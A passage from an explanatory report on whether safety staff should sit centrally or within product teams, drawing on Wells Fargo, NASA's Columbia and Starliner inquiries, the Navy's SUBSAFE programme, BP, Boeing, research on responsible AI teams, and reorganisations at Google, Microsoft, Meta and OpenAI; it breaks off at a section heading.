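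The second inquiry concerned Wells Fargo, one of the largest banks in the United States. In 2016, the bank agreed to pay $185 million in penalties because employees had opened perhaps two million accounts that customers had not asked for. Its independent directors published their own investigation in April 2017 and put most of the blame on sales targets and on managers who pressed branch staff to meet them. This is a clear case of Holmstrom and Milgrom's problem, since the bank could count new accounts far more easily than it could tell whether customers wanted them.

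The directors also blamed the bank's structure. Wells Fargo let its divisions run themselves, and the retail division's senior risk officer reported mainly to the division's head. The group's chief risk officer could try to persuade the division's head to change the sales targets, but had little authority to insist. Other central departments treated each case of misconduct as the fault of an individual employee and were slow to see a pattern. The bank later moved risk staff from the divisions to the central risk function.

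Directors who investigate their own bank have an interest in blaming the managers below them. But their account of the structure is consistent with the penalties and with the reorganisation that followed. It also counts against embedding safety staff in product teams, because the retail division's risk officer was close enough to the business to know about the problem but worked for the person with the most to lose from admitting it.

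### How far this carries over to technology companies

Berg could measure the effect of review because mortgages default often and soon. A technology company might copy the method by having its central safety group give each release a risk score, review those above a fixed cutoff, and compare outcomes for releases just above and just below it. For common failures, such as a chatbot's wrong answers about medicine doses, this could show within months whether review reduces them.

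Testing whether central review reduces serious failures would take far too long. Suppose one in 100 of the invented company's releases causes a serious incident, and central review would halve that. Even with the more efficient test of choosing releases for review at random, the company would have to follow about 9,300 releases to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. At 30 releases a week, that would take six years. If only one release in 1,000 caused a serious incident, it would take about 60 years.

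The bank also had a direct interest in its risk managers' success, because it lost its own money when a loan went bad. Much of the harm from an unsafe AI model would fall on people outside the company, so the company has less reason to support the reviewers who prevent it. Wells Fargo is closer to the AI company's situation, because the unwanted accounts mainly harmed customers, and the division that opened them looked successful for years. But HBOS lost its own money, so even a direct interest in avoiding losses does not guarantee that a company will listen to its risk function.

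The risk managers in Berg's study also had an easier job than a technology company's safety group. The average loan they reviewed was about €139,000, so at a margin of 1 per cent, refusing one cost the bank around €1,400 a year. Nobody would appeal to the chief executive over that amount. A product team will certainly appeal if the safety group refuses to approve a new AI model, because the refusal may hold up a year's work and a large part of the company's expected revenue.

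## What do accident investigations say about where the safety function should sit?

Stopping a spacecraft, an oil well or an airliner is also expensive, and the people who want to stop it often work for the organisation that would pay for the delay. After a disaster, investigators can read internal emails and ask staff who could have objected and why they did not. Their reports on NASA, the US Navy, BP and Boeing are all relevant to where safety staff should sit, and each organisation changed its structure afterwards.

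### Safety staff on the shuttle's budget

On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank of the space shuttle Columbia during launch and hit its wing. Engineers asked for pictures of the damage, and shuttle managers refused. Columbia broke up on its way home on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) attributes the accident to NASA's structure and culture as much as to the foam strike. The shuttle programme was responsible for cost and schedule, but it also set its own technical requirements and decided when to waive them. It also still paid for the safety checks on its own work, as a National Research Council committee had found in 1993, so its budget determined how much checking it got. One manager at the Johnson Space Center held four roles across the centre, the programme and headquarters.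 This manager advised the programme on safety and also ran the pre-launch safety review for headquarters, and so had to give an independent opinion of their own work.

NASA was warned repeatedly that its safety staff lacked independence. In 1986, the commission on the Challenger disaster called for an independent safety office with direct authority across the agency. NASA created the office but gave it neither that authority nor control of its funding. Congress's auditors criticised this funding arrangement in 1990, and a 1999 review found that safety staff were still not independent enough.

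By 2003, the shuttle had 4,222 listed hazards that could destroy the vehicle and kill its crew. The programme had waivers for 3,233 of them, and more than a third of those waivers had gone ten years without review.

Besides the problem with funding, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that safety staff could not carry out detailed analyses of their own. In meetings they had to accept the programme's conclusions or argue with people who nearly always knew more. They attended the discussions of the foam strike but said very little. Engineers raised the alarm, but their emails never reached the mission's managers. Those managers expected the engineers to prove that the shuttle was in danger, which they could not do without pictures of the wing. A safety office with its own budget would probably have said just as little if nobody there could work out what foam does to a wing.

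### NASA's technical authorities

The board recommended taking technical requirements away from the shuttle programme. An independent engineering authority, funded by headquarters and with no responsibility for cost or schedule, would write the requirements, grant any waivers and check that each shuttle was ready to launch. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," board member Stephen Turcotte told reporters, according to Warwick.

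NASA first gave this authority to individual experts known as warrant holders. One covered the shuttle's orbiter and another its propulsion, for example, and they drew their funding from a common pool. In 2006 a new administrator, Michael Griffin, began moving the authority to senior engineers in the ordinary engineering departments of NASA's centres, closer to the people doing the technical work.

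NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* sets out the revised rules. NASA has separate technical authorities for engineering, safety and health, and pays them independently of the programmes they oversee. Engineering managers, not programme managers, sign the engineering authority's appraisal. A programme that wants a waiver from one of the authorities' requirements must accept their decision or appeal it. On other decisions, an authority who disagrees can take the dispute up through management as far as the administrator, but the programme can generally go ahead in the meantime if it tells the next level up. NASA (2023) kept technical authority in its revised governance handbook.

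The first shuttle flight after Columbia, in July 2005, shed another large piece of foam. BTW Media reports that an independent group had judged before the flight that NASA met the intent of 12 of the board's 15 conditions for flying again. The shuttle flew until 2011 without losing another crew. This is weak evidence for the new structure. NASA had lost two shuttles in the first 113 flights, and at that rate it would have had about a two in three chance of safely completing the 22 flights after Columbia.

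In June 2024, Boeing's Starliner capsule carried two astronauts to the International Space Station, and five of its thrusters failed on the approach. Before launch, NASA had accepted the risk of thruster problems without finding their cause. The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026) describes the investigation that NASA published in February 2026. Witnesses said that managers believed they could succeed only if Starliner flew, and one compared arguing the opposite case to "pushing a rock uphill". Some felt that NASA had to show the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to prove it was safe. Columbia's engineers had also been expected to show that their spacecraft was unsafe, 21 years earlier.

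Separate funding and reporting lines had not prevented this. One reason may be that NASA had bought Starliner under a hands-off contract. According to Aerospace America, the investigators found that this approach left the agency without the knowledge it needed to certify the spacecraft confidently. NASA eventually took the cautious option of returning the capsule empty and bringing the astronauts home in another spacecraft, but only after the crew had flown.

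NASA's outside safety advisers still support technical authority. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA’s 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk* (2026) lists the four principles they say it rests on: independence from cost and schedule pressure, consistent standards across programmes, enough resources, and lasting commitment from leaders. A reorganisation can directly provide only the independence.

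### Why the Navy uses three offices

SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, was one of the Columbia board's favourite examples of good practice. The Navy created it after the submarine Thresher sank during a deep dive in April 1963 with 129 people aboard. Sullivan (2003), in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, told Congress that the exact cause is unknown, but that at least one pipe joint had probably failed and flooded the engine room. During Thresher's last stay in a shipyard, inspectors who had been instructed not to delay the vessel tested 145 of its about 3,000 such joints and found 14 per cent substandard. At that rate, more than 400 joints may have been defective.

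Under SUBSAFE, as Sullivan described it in 2003, three independent offices at headquarters have to agree that a submarine is safe:

- The programme manager runs construction or repair, answers for cost and schedule, and collects the evidence that the submarine meets its requirements.
- The technical authority, a group of engineers with formal responsibility for particular subjects, sets the requirements and decides on any exceptions.
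- The safety and quality assurance office audits the organisations doing the work to see whether they complied.

The programme manager presents the evidence to a senior official with representatives of the other two offices present, and any of the three can stop the process until they have resolved a problem.

Debates about technology companies usually consider two parties, a product team and a safety group. SUBSAFE has three, because it divides the safety side into technical experts and auditors. Suppose a shipyard wants to fit a valve that falls slightly short of its requirement. The programme manager has a deadline, and so a reason to say yes. An auditor has no deadline but may not know how much pressure the valve can take. The technical expert does know, but if the expert also ran the audits, they could let the valve through informally and nobody else would find out. Because the auditors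 are separate, the expert has to put the exception in writing or the auditors will report the valve as a breach.

This arrangement largely solves the problem of reviewers who don't understand the work. Engineers judge the engineering, while auditors only need to check the yard's records against the requirements. Work without records isn't certified, however good it is. SUBSAFE also covers only keeping water out and getting a flooding submarine back to the surface, while other programmes deal with fire, weapons and reactors.

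The invented company could copy this by splitting its central group of 20. Twelve people might research risks, write standards and rule on exceptions, while the other eight, under a different executive, audited the product teams' test records. The requirements would be much harder to copy, because engineers understand leaking pipes far better than anyone understands a new AI model.

According to Sullivan, the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. In the following 40 years it lost only one that way, the Scorpion in 1968, which did not have SUBSAFE certification.

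The comparison exaggerates the change, however, because 13 of the 16 were much more primitive submarines that sank before the end of 1945. Between then and the Thresher disaster, the Navy lost only two, one after a battery explosion and one after a collision. At that rate, it would have expected to lose between four and five in the next 40 years, with about a one in 20 chance of losing no more than one. The loss rate probably did fall, though better submarines may explain part of the drop.

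The three-way division deserves less credit for the Navy's loss record than it seems to, because the Navy set up the independent safety and quality office only in 1985 and had not lost a certified submarine in the 22 years before that either. But the new office's audits and a review by senior engineers found that people had grown complacent from past success and had begun to treat requirements as goals. The audits exposed this before another submarine sank, which is better evidence for a separate compliance office than the loss record is.

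### BP after two disasters

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. A panel chaired by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, examined BP's five US refineries and reported in January 2007. It found that BP had given refinery managers a lot of freedom without clearly defining what it expected of them on process safety, which means preventing fires, explosions and dangerous leaks. Many people at BP worked on process safety, but the refining business had no senior leader dedicated to it. BP had also taken falling injury rates as a sign that its refineries were safe, although a count of falls and cuts is a poor measure of the risk of an explosion.

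BP responded by building up a central safety and operations group and writing a common set of operating rules. Neither prevented the blowout at its Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010, which killed 11 people on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig.

Shortly before the blowout, BP had also moved its well engineers into a separate reporting line from the people running drilling operations. Three days before the blowout, the manager overseeing the rig for BP emailed his boss that since the split he no longer knew what he was allowed to decide. The chief counsel to the US presidential commission on the spill published the email in 2011. It shows that a reorganisation meant to strengthen engineering can leave people unsure of their authority while dangerous work continues, though one email is not enough to show that the new reporting line contributed to the blowout.

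In September 2010, BP announced a much more powerful Safety and Operational Risk function under Mark Bly, who had also run the earlier central group. The new function set common standards, audited compliance and had authority to intervene in any of BP's technical activities. Its specialists worked inside BP's operating units but reported to the central function, so they could know a site well without depending on its manager for a good appraisal. However, working there every day still exposed them to capture.

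BP's annual reports count 74 of the most serious leaks and other process safety events in 2011 and 28 in 2014. But BP sold two large refineries in 2013, including Texas City, and was selling oilfields throughout this period, so it had fewer places where something could leak. It had also based staff bonuses for the last three months of 2010 entirely on safety. As with Microsoft's security reforms, the change in structure came with a change in pay, and we can't separate their effects using these figures. Even after the improvement, a fire killed two workers in September 2022 at a refinery that BP operated near Toledo, Ohio.

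### Boeing's engineers get a new boss

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after a flight-control system repeatedly pushed their noses down. At the time, Boeing's engineers reported mainly to the managers of its business units and aircraft programmes. In September 2019, a board committee recommended that the engineers report to the chief engineer, who would report to the chief executive. Boeing adopted the recommendation and also created a central product safety organisation.

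The crashes also raised questions about the Boeing employees who approve designs and aircraft on behalf of the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Boeing pays these employees, but their job may require them to refuse what it wants. A US House of Representatives committee investigated the crashes, and its 2020 report cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39 per cent of the approval staff who responded reported undue pressure. In 2021 and 2022, Boeing changed how it managed these employees.

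Congress also ordered an outside review of Boeing's safety culture. The expert panel's report, which the FAA published in February 2024, draws on more than 250 interviews, seven surveys and 4,000 pages of company documents. According to The Air Current, the panel found that Boeing's new management structure for approval staff had reduced opportunities for interference.

But the new structure still left room for retaliation, including through pay (6abc, *Boeing news*, 2024), and many of the people it was meant to protect did not trust it. Some approval staff said that managers had treated them differently or reassigned them. Others told the panel that they had not received an expected pay rise after raising safety concerns, according to ArcaMax's *Boeing workers still scared to raise safety concerns, say FAA-appointed experts*, which adds that Boeing had not fully carried out its changes.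 Elsewhere in the company, the managers who decided on pay and promotion usually also investigated safety reports, sometimes about their own chain of command. The panel also found a "disconnect" between senior managers and other staff over safety culture (Koenig, 2024).

The panel made 53 recommendations, 44 of them to Boeing alone, and the FAA accepted them all, according to the agency's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024). In September 2025, the FAA proposed fining Boeing about $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It alleged, among other things, that a Boeing employee had pressed a member of the approval staff to sign off a 737 MAX that did not meet the requirements, so that the company could deliver it on time.

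Changing whom design engineers report to would have done little to prevent some failures. In January 2024, a panel covering an unused door opening blew out of a 737 MAX in flight because workers had removed it in the factory and put it back without its bolts. US accident investigators concluded in 2025 that Boeing had not given its factory staff adequate training, guidance and oversight for removing parts.

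### Does structure create culture?

Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist who advised US investigators on both BP disasters, argues in *Organising for Safety* (2019) that culture is the way a group habitually does things, and that these habits follow from its structure: who reports to whom, who appraises them and what earns a bonus. He therefore thinks companies start in the wrong place when they respond to a finding of poor safety culture with speeches and training, as they often do. A company that wants its engineers to resist commercial pressure should instead put them in a reporting line that bypasses the managers under that pressure and leads to somebody senior enough to argue with the heads of the business.

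The shuttle programme fits this argument well. Telling safety staff to speak up would have achieved little while the programme paid for their work and held nearly all the information. Boeing is harder for the argument to explain, because its engineers had a new reporting line in 2019 and staff still feared retaliation in 2024. Hopkins could reply that Boeing left too much power over pay with the managers who already had it. This is plausible, but a supporter can blame almost any failure on an incomplete reorganisation, which makes the theory difficult to test. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which itself recommended a new structure, warned that culture can survive reorganisations and changes of staff.

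Drew Rae and David Provan, two safety researchers, raise a different doubt in *Safety work versus the safety of work* (2019). They use "safety work" for what an organisation does in the name of safety, such as meetings, audits, risk assessments and campaigns, and "the safety of work" for the protection of people from harm as they do the organisation's ordinary jobs. Some safety work, such as putting a guard on a machine, directly improves that protection. Much of the rest expresses commitment, reassures outsiders or keeps the paperwork in order, and an organisation may continue it for years without evidence that it prevents accidents. As in Meyer and Rowan's theory, it survives because people expect to see it.

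A stronger central safety group will almost certainly do more safety work, but whether anybody is safer depends on what changes in the product. The shuttle programme had thousands of hazard records, and the Columbia board found that many hazard reports rested on phrases such as "believed" or on the fact that earlier flights had survived. Moving the people who wrote those reports to an independent office would not by itself have made the shuttle safer.

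Hopkins's case for separate staff is strongest where they can change the work itself, as the Navy's technical authority does when it refuses an exception, and weaker where they mostly audit forms. To tell which kind of group it has, a company could count the designs, tests or releases that the group caused to change last year, rather than the reviews it completed.

### The organisations nobody investigates

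Investigators can often show in detail how a particular warning failed to reach a particular manager. Showing that a different structure would have made a disaster less likely is much harder, because they study organisations that have already had a disaster.

Suppose 80 of 100 companies pay their safety staff out of project budgets, and five of the 100 have a disaster. Even if the funding source makes no difference, investigators should expect to find this arrangement at four of the five. To learn whether it matters, they would have to examine the other 95 as well. The Baker panel made no findings about companies other than BP, but said it was under no illusion that the faults were confined to BP. If competitors had the same faults but no explosions, the faults explain less about BP's explosion than they seem to.

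Hindsight makes the problem worse. Investigators search for emails in which engineers predicted a disaster only after the disaster has happened, so it is hard to know how often managers were right to carry on despite such warnings.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board compared NASA with organisations it chose for their good safety records. Those organisations may share advantages besides their structure, such as steady budgets and experienced staff, and the board would not have chosen organisations with the same structure but worse luck.

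One of the board's comparisons includes failure rates. The Aerospace Corporation independently checks rockets for the US Air Force from design to launch, free of schedule and cost pressures. The board reports that 2.9 per cent of launches with this checking failed, compared with 14.6 per cent in the commercial sector. But the two groups may have flown different rockets and payloads, and their customers may have spent different amounts on reliability. The Aerospace Corporation also had 2,200 technical staff and its own laboratories, so the figures don't separate the effect of its independence from the effect of its expertise.

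## What happens to responsible AI, privacy and integrity teams inside technology companies?

To learn how technology companies treat their safety staff, researchers usually have to ask the staff, because they can't read internal emails as accident investigators can. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people in the industry, published between 2019 and August 2025. The studies concern responsible AI, the name many companies use for work on whether their AI systems are fair, private, transparent and safe.

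More than 120 of the studies mention that responsible AI work gets lower priority than building and releasing AI systems. Product teams often set the schedule and budget for responsible AI staff's tests, so the staff test less thoroughly than they would like. Managers resist fixes that would cost money or delay a launch, much as Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory would predict.

The evidence is weaker than the number of studies suggests. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, with an average of 27 people each, and only two ran controlled experiments. Responsible AI staff know how their colleagues treat them, but their saying they need more time and money is weak evidence of a shortage, because people in most departments would say the same. Interviews also can't show whether a product became safer, or whether the same staff would have achieved more in a different part of the company. The findings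 are not all independent either, because researchers often find interviewees through other interviewees, and most interviewees are in the United States and Europe.

Most of the studies also concern older kinds of AI, such as models that score loan applicants. Deng and colleagues say it is unclear how far the findings apply to generative AI, and call for research inside companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Five of the nine reviewers work for Microsoft, and all nine had written studies that met the review's criteria, so they know the field well but are not outsiders. Still, people in many different jobs have made the same complaint since 2019, and they are unlikely to all be wrong about whose priorities prevail when a launch date is at stake.

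### From volunteers to specialists

Much responsible AI work began informally. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2021) draws on interviews conducted in late 2019 with 26 people in 19 organisations. Fourteen worked only on responsible AI, and 11 volunteered on top of another job. Some volunteers had trouble explaining the work in their appraisals. Several companies created a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models about to go into use.

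Companies mostly acted when they feared bad publicity. Some interviewees got their colleagues' attention by asking what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out about a problem. This question is useful for harms that a journalist could discover and explain, but it does little for harms that nobody outside the company would notice.

Rakova and colleagues also held a workshop at a machine learning conference, where 13 groups discussed an imaginary AI company. Several groups wanted people at many levels to be able to veto an AI system, including ordinary employees, internal committees, investors and board members. Nobody would be able to overrule a veto. The participants had chosen to attend a session on responsible AI and were describing what they wanted, so their answers are not evidence that such vetoes work.

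Having several vetoes also makes a company more likely to block harmless releases. Suppose five people or committees can each stop a release, and each wrongly stops 5 per cent of harmless ones. If their mistakes are independent, the company will block about 23 per cent of its harmless releases.

The work has become more professional since then. According to Deng and colleagues, studies from 2019 to 2022 mostly describe individuals improvising, while those since 2023 describe regular fairness tests, formal company policies and specialists with job titles. At some companies, keeping good records of how a model performs now counts towards an employee's performance targets. Some of this evidence comes from comparing surveys of different people, which can be misleading. But Vaast interviewed the same 26 people in 2020 and 2023, and they said the field had come to take AI ethics more seriously.

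Staffing has improved less. Studies from 2024 and 2025 still report far fewer people working on responsible AI than on building models, and many link the shortage to burnout. Start-ups have even more trouble finding time for the work than large companies do.

Lack of knowledge is as common a complaint as lack of priority. More than 120 of the studies report that people doing responsible AI work, including some whose official job it is, lack the expertise they need. In one study, participants deleted the column for sex from a model's data to stop the model from discriminating. This often fails because a model can infer sex from other details, such as a person's occupation. In another, many participants ran every fairness measure in a software toolkit without understanding them, then used the ones they picked to argue that the model was fair.

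This complicates leaving mitigation to product teams. A team that deletes the column may wrongly believe it has fixed the problem, so a central group would have to check the fix as well as write the standard.

### Central teams that product teams ignore

For *It is currently hodgepodge*, Varanasi and Goyal (2023) interviewed 23 people in 10 organisations, some of which had central teams to advise product teams on responsible AI. Product staff often didn't know whom to contact or when. A manager who ran one of these programmes described internal web pages that sent people to many different places. Some product teams came to the central team with a list of possible harms and ideas for dealing with them. Others had hardly thought about the subject and came because they had been told to. Still others had been told to find help but had never heard of the central team.

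Elsewhere the work fell to people inside product teams, whom Varanasi and Goyal call "vigilantes" because they appointed themselves. Like embedded staff, they knew the product and could raise problems early. But they did this on top of their normal jobs, often without official recognition, and two interviewees described giving it up.

Central decisions can also discourage product teams from thinking for themselves, so that they come to regard safety as somebody else's job. One engineer said that people "above my pay grade" had already cleared a project's ethics by the time it arrived, and that the engineer's job was to carry out their instructions. One engineer's comment is not enough to establish how common this is.

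The same study's findings on privacy and security were more encouraging. Eighteen of the 23 interviewees were comfortable discussing them and said they had matured over time. Companies had stable rules and dedicated teams for both. So a central group can apparently become a normal part of how engineers work, at least when it has had years to establish itself and, for privacy, laws to cite.

*I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (Nahar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) draws on about 22 hours of observing meetings and working sessions at one technology organisation in 2023. The organisation's central governance team had written templates and step-by-step instructions and offered training and coaching, but data scientists largely ignored them. In the project meetings the researchers observed, responsible AI came up once, in passing. One data scientist filled in a template but skipped the sections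 on fairness and validation. Another team completed its templates after the work was done, solely to show clients that it had complied.

One developer said she would use the templates only if the company made them compulsory. This suggests that the problem was that the central team could only advise, and that the company should turn its advice into a standard. Nahar and colleagues doubt this would work, because data scientists did the bare minimum even when their own managers asked them directly. If the templates had been compulsory, data scientists might have completed more of them without thinking any harder. The researchers observed only one organisation and may have missed useful conversations outside the meetings.

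They then ran an experiment on how to get people to think. Twenty-nine practitioners, most of them not responsible AI enthusiasts, assessed the possible harms of their own systems using a tool based on Microsoft's template. Some saw fairly generic stories of AI causing harm, while others saw more surprising and specific ones. In one of the surprising stories, a maintenance system learns that hardly anyone uses a building's accessibility lift and keeps postponing repairs, until the lift traps the one employee who depends on it.

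People who saw the surprising stories spent about ten times as long looking for harms and added about five times as many new categories of harm. The experiment measured attention during a single session, and nobody checked whether the participants later changed their products. But it suggests that a central group might get more from a product team by describing one plausible way the team's product could hurt someone than by sending a blank form.

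Some managers see no need for a central team. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed a director at a large technology company who had never consulted its fairness team. The director said that a small team could not keep auditing every product, and that each product team had its own standards and launch reviews. The director also said that ethical problems rarely arose because the company was well managed. Academics had repeatedly criticised the director's part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

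The director was right that a small team cannot review everything. But that does not mean product teams' own reviews catch what the small team would have caught, and in this case outsiders had apparently found problems that those reviews missed.

Companies whose divisions run themselves have a similar problem on a larger scale. *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations* describes an assessment of LVMH, a luxury goods group with more than 50 business units. Its responsible AI charter formally applied to all of them, but the group was still developing a way to check compliance. Some units tested their models for fairness, while others looked only at performance. The charter's influence depended heavily on personal relationships and on whether a unit had its own enthusiast. Even willing teams were unsure which tests suited their product.

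The researchers, some of whom work for LVMH, recommend setting minimum standards for every unit and providing tools and advice centrally, while making each unit responsible for using them. Nobody has tested whether this works better. A technology company could copy one of the group's advantages. The group had helped develop more than half of the AI systems its units used, so it could build in safeguards before the units received them.

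Communication is a problem in other industries too. For *Trust and Transparency in AI*, McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 people working with AI in Ireland and the UK. Ten complained that departments did not talk to each other, and ten wanted clearer lines of responsibility.

In MIT Sloan Management Review's *Managing RAI Requires a Central Team*, 11 of 12 panellists favoured a mixture of central and local control. The article also warns that a central team without clear decision rights will have responsibility but no authority. Some panellists run responsible AI programmes at large companies, so their support for a central team is unsurprising. But the panel's views match what went wrong at LVMH, where the centre could write a charter but could not yet tell who was following it.

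### Staff who bear the risk themselves

Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people and interviewed 25, most of them current or former ethics staff at technology companies. Many of the others declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. These refusals could bias the results either way, since the interviews may over-represent people with a grievance and miss those with the most to lose by talking.

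The ethics staff mostly found product teams friendly, but they lacked the authority to require changes because product managers controlled the time and money. They relied on persuasion instead. One avoided words such as "fairness" and offered to help make a better product. Some concentrated on interested teams and stopped dealing with those that were indifferent or annoyed. This is a sensible use of one person's limited time, but it may leave the least careful teams with the least scrutiny.

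Ethics staff also had to make their case in financial terms. One intern worked for a company that depended on keeping users engaged. To justify slowing the product down, the intern's team had to show that failing to act would cost the company more money than acting. The intern never saw anyone produce evidence that strong. The team lacked much of the data it needed, as did the engineers who worried about Columbia's wing.

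Several interviewees felt that objecting to a launch put their careers at risk. One had started the AI ethics work at a previous company and left because of the strain of expecting to find a serious problem just before or after a launch. They would then have had to act as a whistleblower, with no protection. Many said the pressure was greater for people from marginalised groups, who were also often the most committed to the work. They mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google in 2020 made headlines.

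A company can reduce this risk by requiring a reviewer's written opinion on every high-risk release. Writing an unfavourable opinion is then part of the reviewer's job and looks less like disloyalty. The rule is not enough on its own, though, since some of Boeing's approval staff had such a duty and still feared retaliation.

Frequent reorganisations make persuasion harder still. The intern had three different bosses in three months and could not find out what earlier staff had tried. If each of the invented company's 40 product teams got a new manager every 18 months, the central group would have to win over about 27 new managers a year. This is less of a problem for a group that can enforce a written standard, because the standard still applies after the manager who agreed to it has left.

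### Two accounts of privacy work

Large companies employed privacy officers long before they had responsible AI teams, so the history of privacy work in companies gives some idea of how responsible AI teams develop. Two books reach very different conclusions about that history.

For *Privacy on the Ground* (2015), Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed corporate privacy officers in the United States and Europe. They favour an arrangement close to hub-and-spoke, in which a senior privacy officer gets privacy onto the board's agenda and deals with regulators and outside critics. People with privacy expertise work inside the business units and make privacy part of ordinary procedures. According to Rakova and colleagues' summary, Bamberger and Mulligan also think broadly worded laws can help, because a company without a simple list of rules to follow must rely on its privacy staff's judgement, which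 gives those staff more power.

Waldman (2021), in *Industry Unbound*, is much more pessimistic. He describes privacy staff who sincerely believe in their work but have little effect on what the company builds. They work on policies, consent notices and assessments while engineers continue to design products that collect large amounts of data. He argues that vague laws make this worse by letting companies decide what counts as compliance. Deng and colleagues compare his findings with Edelman's on anti-discrimination policies and suggest that responsible AI may already be going the same way.

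The books differ partly because their authors talked to different people. Bamberger and Mulligan concentrated on privacy chiefs with strong reputations, who could explain what their programmes were meant to do. Waldman also talked to engineers and more junior staff, who could say how much of the programme reached them. Both accounts could be true of the same company, which might have an influential privacy officer and experts in every division and still sell an app that collects far more data than it needs.

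The surveys in Deng and colleagues' review give Bamberger and Mulligan some support. In the four that asked people in the industry to rank parts of responsible AI, privacy consistently came first, which the reviewers attribute largely to privacy law. Laws and specialist staff have evidently made privacy hard to ignore. Waldman could reply that an engineer may rank privacy first in a survey and still treat it as a form to fill in. To settle this, researchers would have to compare how much data similar products collect at companies with strong and weak privacy offices.

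### Four reorganisations

Technology companies often move or break up these teams. In four well-known cases, Facebook and Google moved most of the staff into larger central groups, while Microsoft and Meta shifted the work towards product teams.

Facebook's Civic Integrity team worked on election misinformation and other political harms. The company dissolved it in December 2020, a month after the US presidential election, and moved its work into a larger central integrity group. Guy Rosen, the executive responsible for integrity, later said the move allowed Facebook to apply what the team had learned from elections to other subjects, such as health. Frances Haugen, a product manager on the team who later gave thousands of internal documents to the press, saw the team's dissolution as a sign that the company was no longer willing to invest in making its platform safe.

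Supporters of the false claim that the US election had been stolen spent weeks organising on Facebook and elsewhere before a crowd attacked the Capitol on 6 January 2021. An internal Facebook analysis found that the company had dealt with individual groups and posts and had been slow to see them as one movement. A dedicated team might have noticed that pattern. But Facebook had also lifted some of its emergency election measures by then, so it is impossible to isolate the effect of dissolving the team.

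Google set up its Responsible Innovation team in 2018. Specialists in ethics, human rights and other fields worked with product teams to check that products met the company's published AI principles, according to Google's *Jen Gennai, Director of Responsible Innovation*. WIRED reported that the team had carried out more than 500 reviews in a year. In early 2024 the team's founder left, and Google moved 90 per cent of the team to its trust and safety group, according to Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team*. OODA Loop's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* reports that a spokesperson said the work would continue in a stronger form but declined to give details.

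Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, gave a fuller explanation that April in a note to staff, *Building for our AI future*. He said that Google had moved some responsibility teams into its central trust and safety group, where it was investing more in testing AI. It was also moving the responsible AI teams in its research division to Google DeepMind, to bring them closer to the people building the models. Pichai said the changes would make responsibility clearer at every level. Google was therefore centralising some of this work while embedding some of it, which is reasonable if the two groups do different jobs. The note also announced wider changes meant to help the company move faster.

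In February 2024, soon after the Responsible Innovation team's move, Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating pictures of people because some of the pictures were historically absurd. Google had developed much of the product while the old team was still in place, so the episode is at least as much evidence about the old arrangement as about the new one.

Microsoft's Ethics and Society team helped designers and engineers apply the company's responsible AI principles to particular products. Platformer, a technology newsletter, reported in March 2023 that the team had about 30 members in 2020. Microsoft cut it to about seven in October 2022, mostly by transferring people to other teams, and laid off the rest in early 2023 as part of 10,000 company-wide job cuts. In 2022, an executive told the team that senior leaders were pressing hard to get OpenAI's latest models to customers quickly,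 and that more of the ethics work would now happen within product teams.

Microsoft kept its central Office of Responsible AI but lost a group that had helped product teams turn general rules into designs. The company said that it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI in that office and in product teams. Whether product teams replaced the lost group's help depends on how much time and expertise they gave to it, which Microsoft did not specify in its statement.

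Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023. Most members moved to the group building generative AI products, and others to AI infrastructure. Meta said this would bring them closer to the development of its main products. Business Insider had reported earlier that year that layoffs had left the team much smaller, and that it had to negotiate at length with other departments before it could put its ideas into practice. If so, the team had little power as a separate group, and its members may have gained some influence by joining the people who write the code. But they also began to answer to managers whose main job was to launch generative AI products.

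All four companies gave plausible reasons, but a company would probably give much the same reasons whether it wanted to strengthen safety work or spend less on it. To tell the difference, outsiders would need to know how many staff still did the work a year later, how many products they reviewed and how many they changed or delayed. Google's 500 reviews would be a useful baseline, but the company has not published a matching figure for the teams that took over the work.

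## What did OpenAI's repeated reorganisations of its safety teams change?

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has moved or dissolved several safety teams since 2024. It has published its rules on who decides whether a model is safe enough to release. In 2026 it also announced several pauses in its own work, so outsiders can compare the reorganisations with some of the decisions that followed. Both kinds of evidence are scarce for Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Meta.

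News reports differ on which teams OpenAI has disbanded. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* lists Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment. In August 2026, The Next Web again counted three, but with Preparedness in place of Mission Alignment, so the date each team was disbanded is more useful than a total.

| Team | Dates | Main job | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
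| Superalignment | July 2023 to May 2024 | Research on controlling AI more capable than people | Both leaders resigned and OpenAI dissolved the team |
| AGI Readiness | Until October 2024 | Advice on whether OpenAI and the world were ready for human-level AI | Its leader resigned and OpenAI dissolved the team |
| Mission Alignment | September 2024 to February 2026 | Explaining OpenAI's mission to staff and the public | OpenAI dissolved the team and gave its leader a new role |
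| Safety teams in general | July 2026 | Testing and safeguards for OpenAI's models | OpenAI put them under the same executive as research |
| Preparedness | From late 2023 | Testing models for catastrophic capabilities | OpenAI divided the work by subject, and denies having disbanded the team |

### Three teams without a veto

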